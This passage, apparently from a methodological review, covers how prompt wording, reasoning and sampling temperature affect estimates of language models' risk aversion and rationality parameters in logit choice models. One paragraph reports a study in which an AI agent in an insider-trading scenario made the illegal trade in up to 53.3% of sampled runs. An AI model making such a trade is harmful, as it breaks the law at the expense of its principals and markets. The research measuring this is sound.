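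Buchanan and Foster repeated the portfolio task with two other wordings. Llama 3.1 8B had a risk aversion of 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a close paraphrase and 0.0002 when a compact layout replaced the full sentences. It was the second most risk averse of the seven open-weight models with the original prompt and the least risk averse with the compact layout. The standard error of the original estimate was only 0.0004, because it reflects how well the formula fits the scores under one wording. If a researcher pooled answers to all three prompts, each wording would have its own $\kappa$ and $\omega$, and the pooled choices would follow a mixture of logit models.

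In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no such task. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In their experiments, the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing or temperature.

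Paraphrasing can change a model's choices a great deal in other settings. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models workplace dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak before a manager approves. They rewrote each dilemma five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing one action differed by 99 percentage points between versions.

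### Why reasoning produces a mixture of logits

When a model reasons before it answers, the final letter depends on the text it has just written. If $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of A is

$$P(A)=\sum_r P_\tau(r)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(r)/\tau}}$$

where $P_\tau(r)$ is the probability of writing $r$ at temperature $\tau$, and $d(r)$ is the score gap between the letters after $r$. Each piece of reasoning leads to its own logit choice, and the overall probability is a mixture of them. Even if a researcher records the final scores in one run, they describe only the reasoning that the model happened to write.

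When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects both the reasoning and the final letter, so it can change which answer is most likely. It can't do this for single-letter answers, because it rescales all the scores together, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out. Suppose a model begins its reasoning by picking one of nine arguments with a single token, and its answer always follows from that argument. Eight of the arguments favour A and each have a 10% probability at temperature 1, while the ninth favours B and has a 20% probability.

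| Sampling temperature | Rate of choosing A, with reasoning | Rate of choosing A, single letter with the same rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature favours the most likely argument, which here supports the less likely answer.

Libert and colleagues placed an AI agent in a published insider-trading scenario, sampled its next message 300 times at each temperature, and counted how often it made the illegal trade. DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. A fixed pair of scores can't produce this pattern, because a rate that starts below 50% can only rise towards 50% as temperature increases. With a mixture, the rate can rise and then fall, because the agent writes many tokens and the temperature changes which messages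 it tends to write.

Reasoning also changed the estimates when Buchanan and Foster allowed it in four of the open-weight models. The scale $\kappa$ rose in all four, so choices became more decisive. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Position bias grew. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. This is the opposite of what Won and colleagues found, so researchers can't count on reasoning to remove position bias.

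### Variation when the prompt and temperature are fixed

DeepSeek's rate of 5.3% at temperature 0 shows that sampling isn't the only source of variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rounding differences described earlier are a likely cause, since one early change in a long text can alter everything that follows.

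Libert and colleagues also repeated whole runs of 300 samples six times, and the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. Much of it may be ordinary sampling error, since with a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest of six such runs would typically differ by about 7 points, but sampling should add no variation at temperature 0.

### Sampling temperature and the rationality parameter

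The researcher or developer sets the sampling temperature $\tau$, whereas the rationality parameter $\beta$ is part of the researcher's model of the choices. The two are different quantities even in the ideal case where Buchanan and Foster's assumptions hold and $\beta=\kappa/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, $\beta$ still differs almost fortyfold between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4.

One would still expect $\beta$ to fall as the temperature rises. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports this for a language model that had to update its beliefs on new evidence, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tested the same prediction on harder decisions, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which insurance claim to investigate. In the other, they chose between draws from urns that paid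 up to 3 dollars, some with partly unknown contents. Each model wrote an assessment of every option before choosing one, about 300 times at each of five temperatures. Helzner fitted a logit model in which beliefs, utilities and $\beta$ were all unknown.

For GPT-4o, $\beta$ fell as the temperature $\tau$ rose in both tasks, with at least a 98% probability that the slope was negative. The table shows the urn task. The last column shows what $\beta$ would be if it were proportional to $1/\tau$, based on the estimate at temperature 1.

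| Sampling temperature | Fitted $\beta$ | $\beta$ if sampling were the only noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 107 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 56 |

The two columns roughly agree at temperatures of 0.7 and above, but at lower temperatures the fitted $\beta$ levels off. The estimates are imprecise (the 90% interval at temperature 1 is 57 to 126), and the prior gives little weight to very large values, though the decline persisted when Helzner tried three other priors. The fit counts every choice that goes against the inferred ranking as an error, even if GPT-4o would make the same choice every time, so most of the remaining noise at temperature 0 probably isn't randomness in the model's answers.

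Helzner points out that a low $\beta$ could also mean that the chooser maximises something other than expected utility or that its preferences change during the session. The temperature affected the written assessments as well as the final choices, so the decline can't be attributed to the choices alone.

The results for Claude are inconclusive. In the insurance task, the estimated slope was −2.9 per unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from −42.9 to 30.8. Helzner calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only slopes steeper than about −36, so it would probably not have detected a decline as steep as GPT-4o's in the same task (−24.6). In the urn task, the probability that Claude's slope was negative was 77%. Claude's $\beta$ may fall with temperature as GPT-4o's does, but testing this would require either more choices or options that differ more in value.
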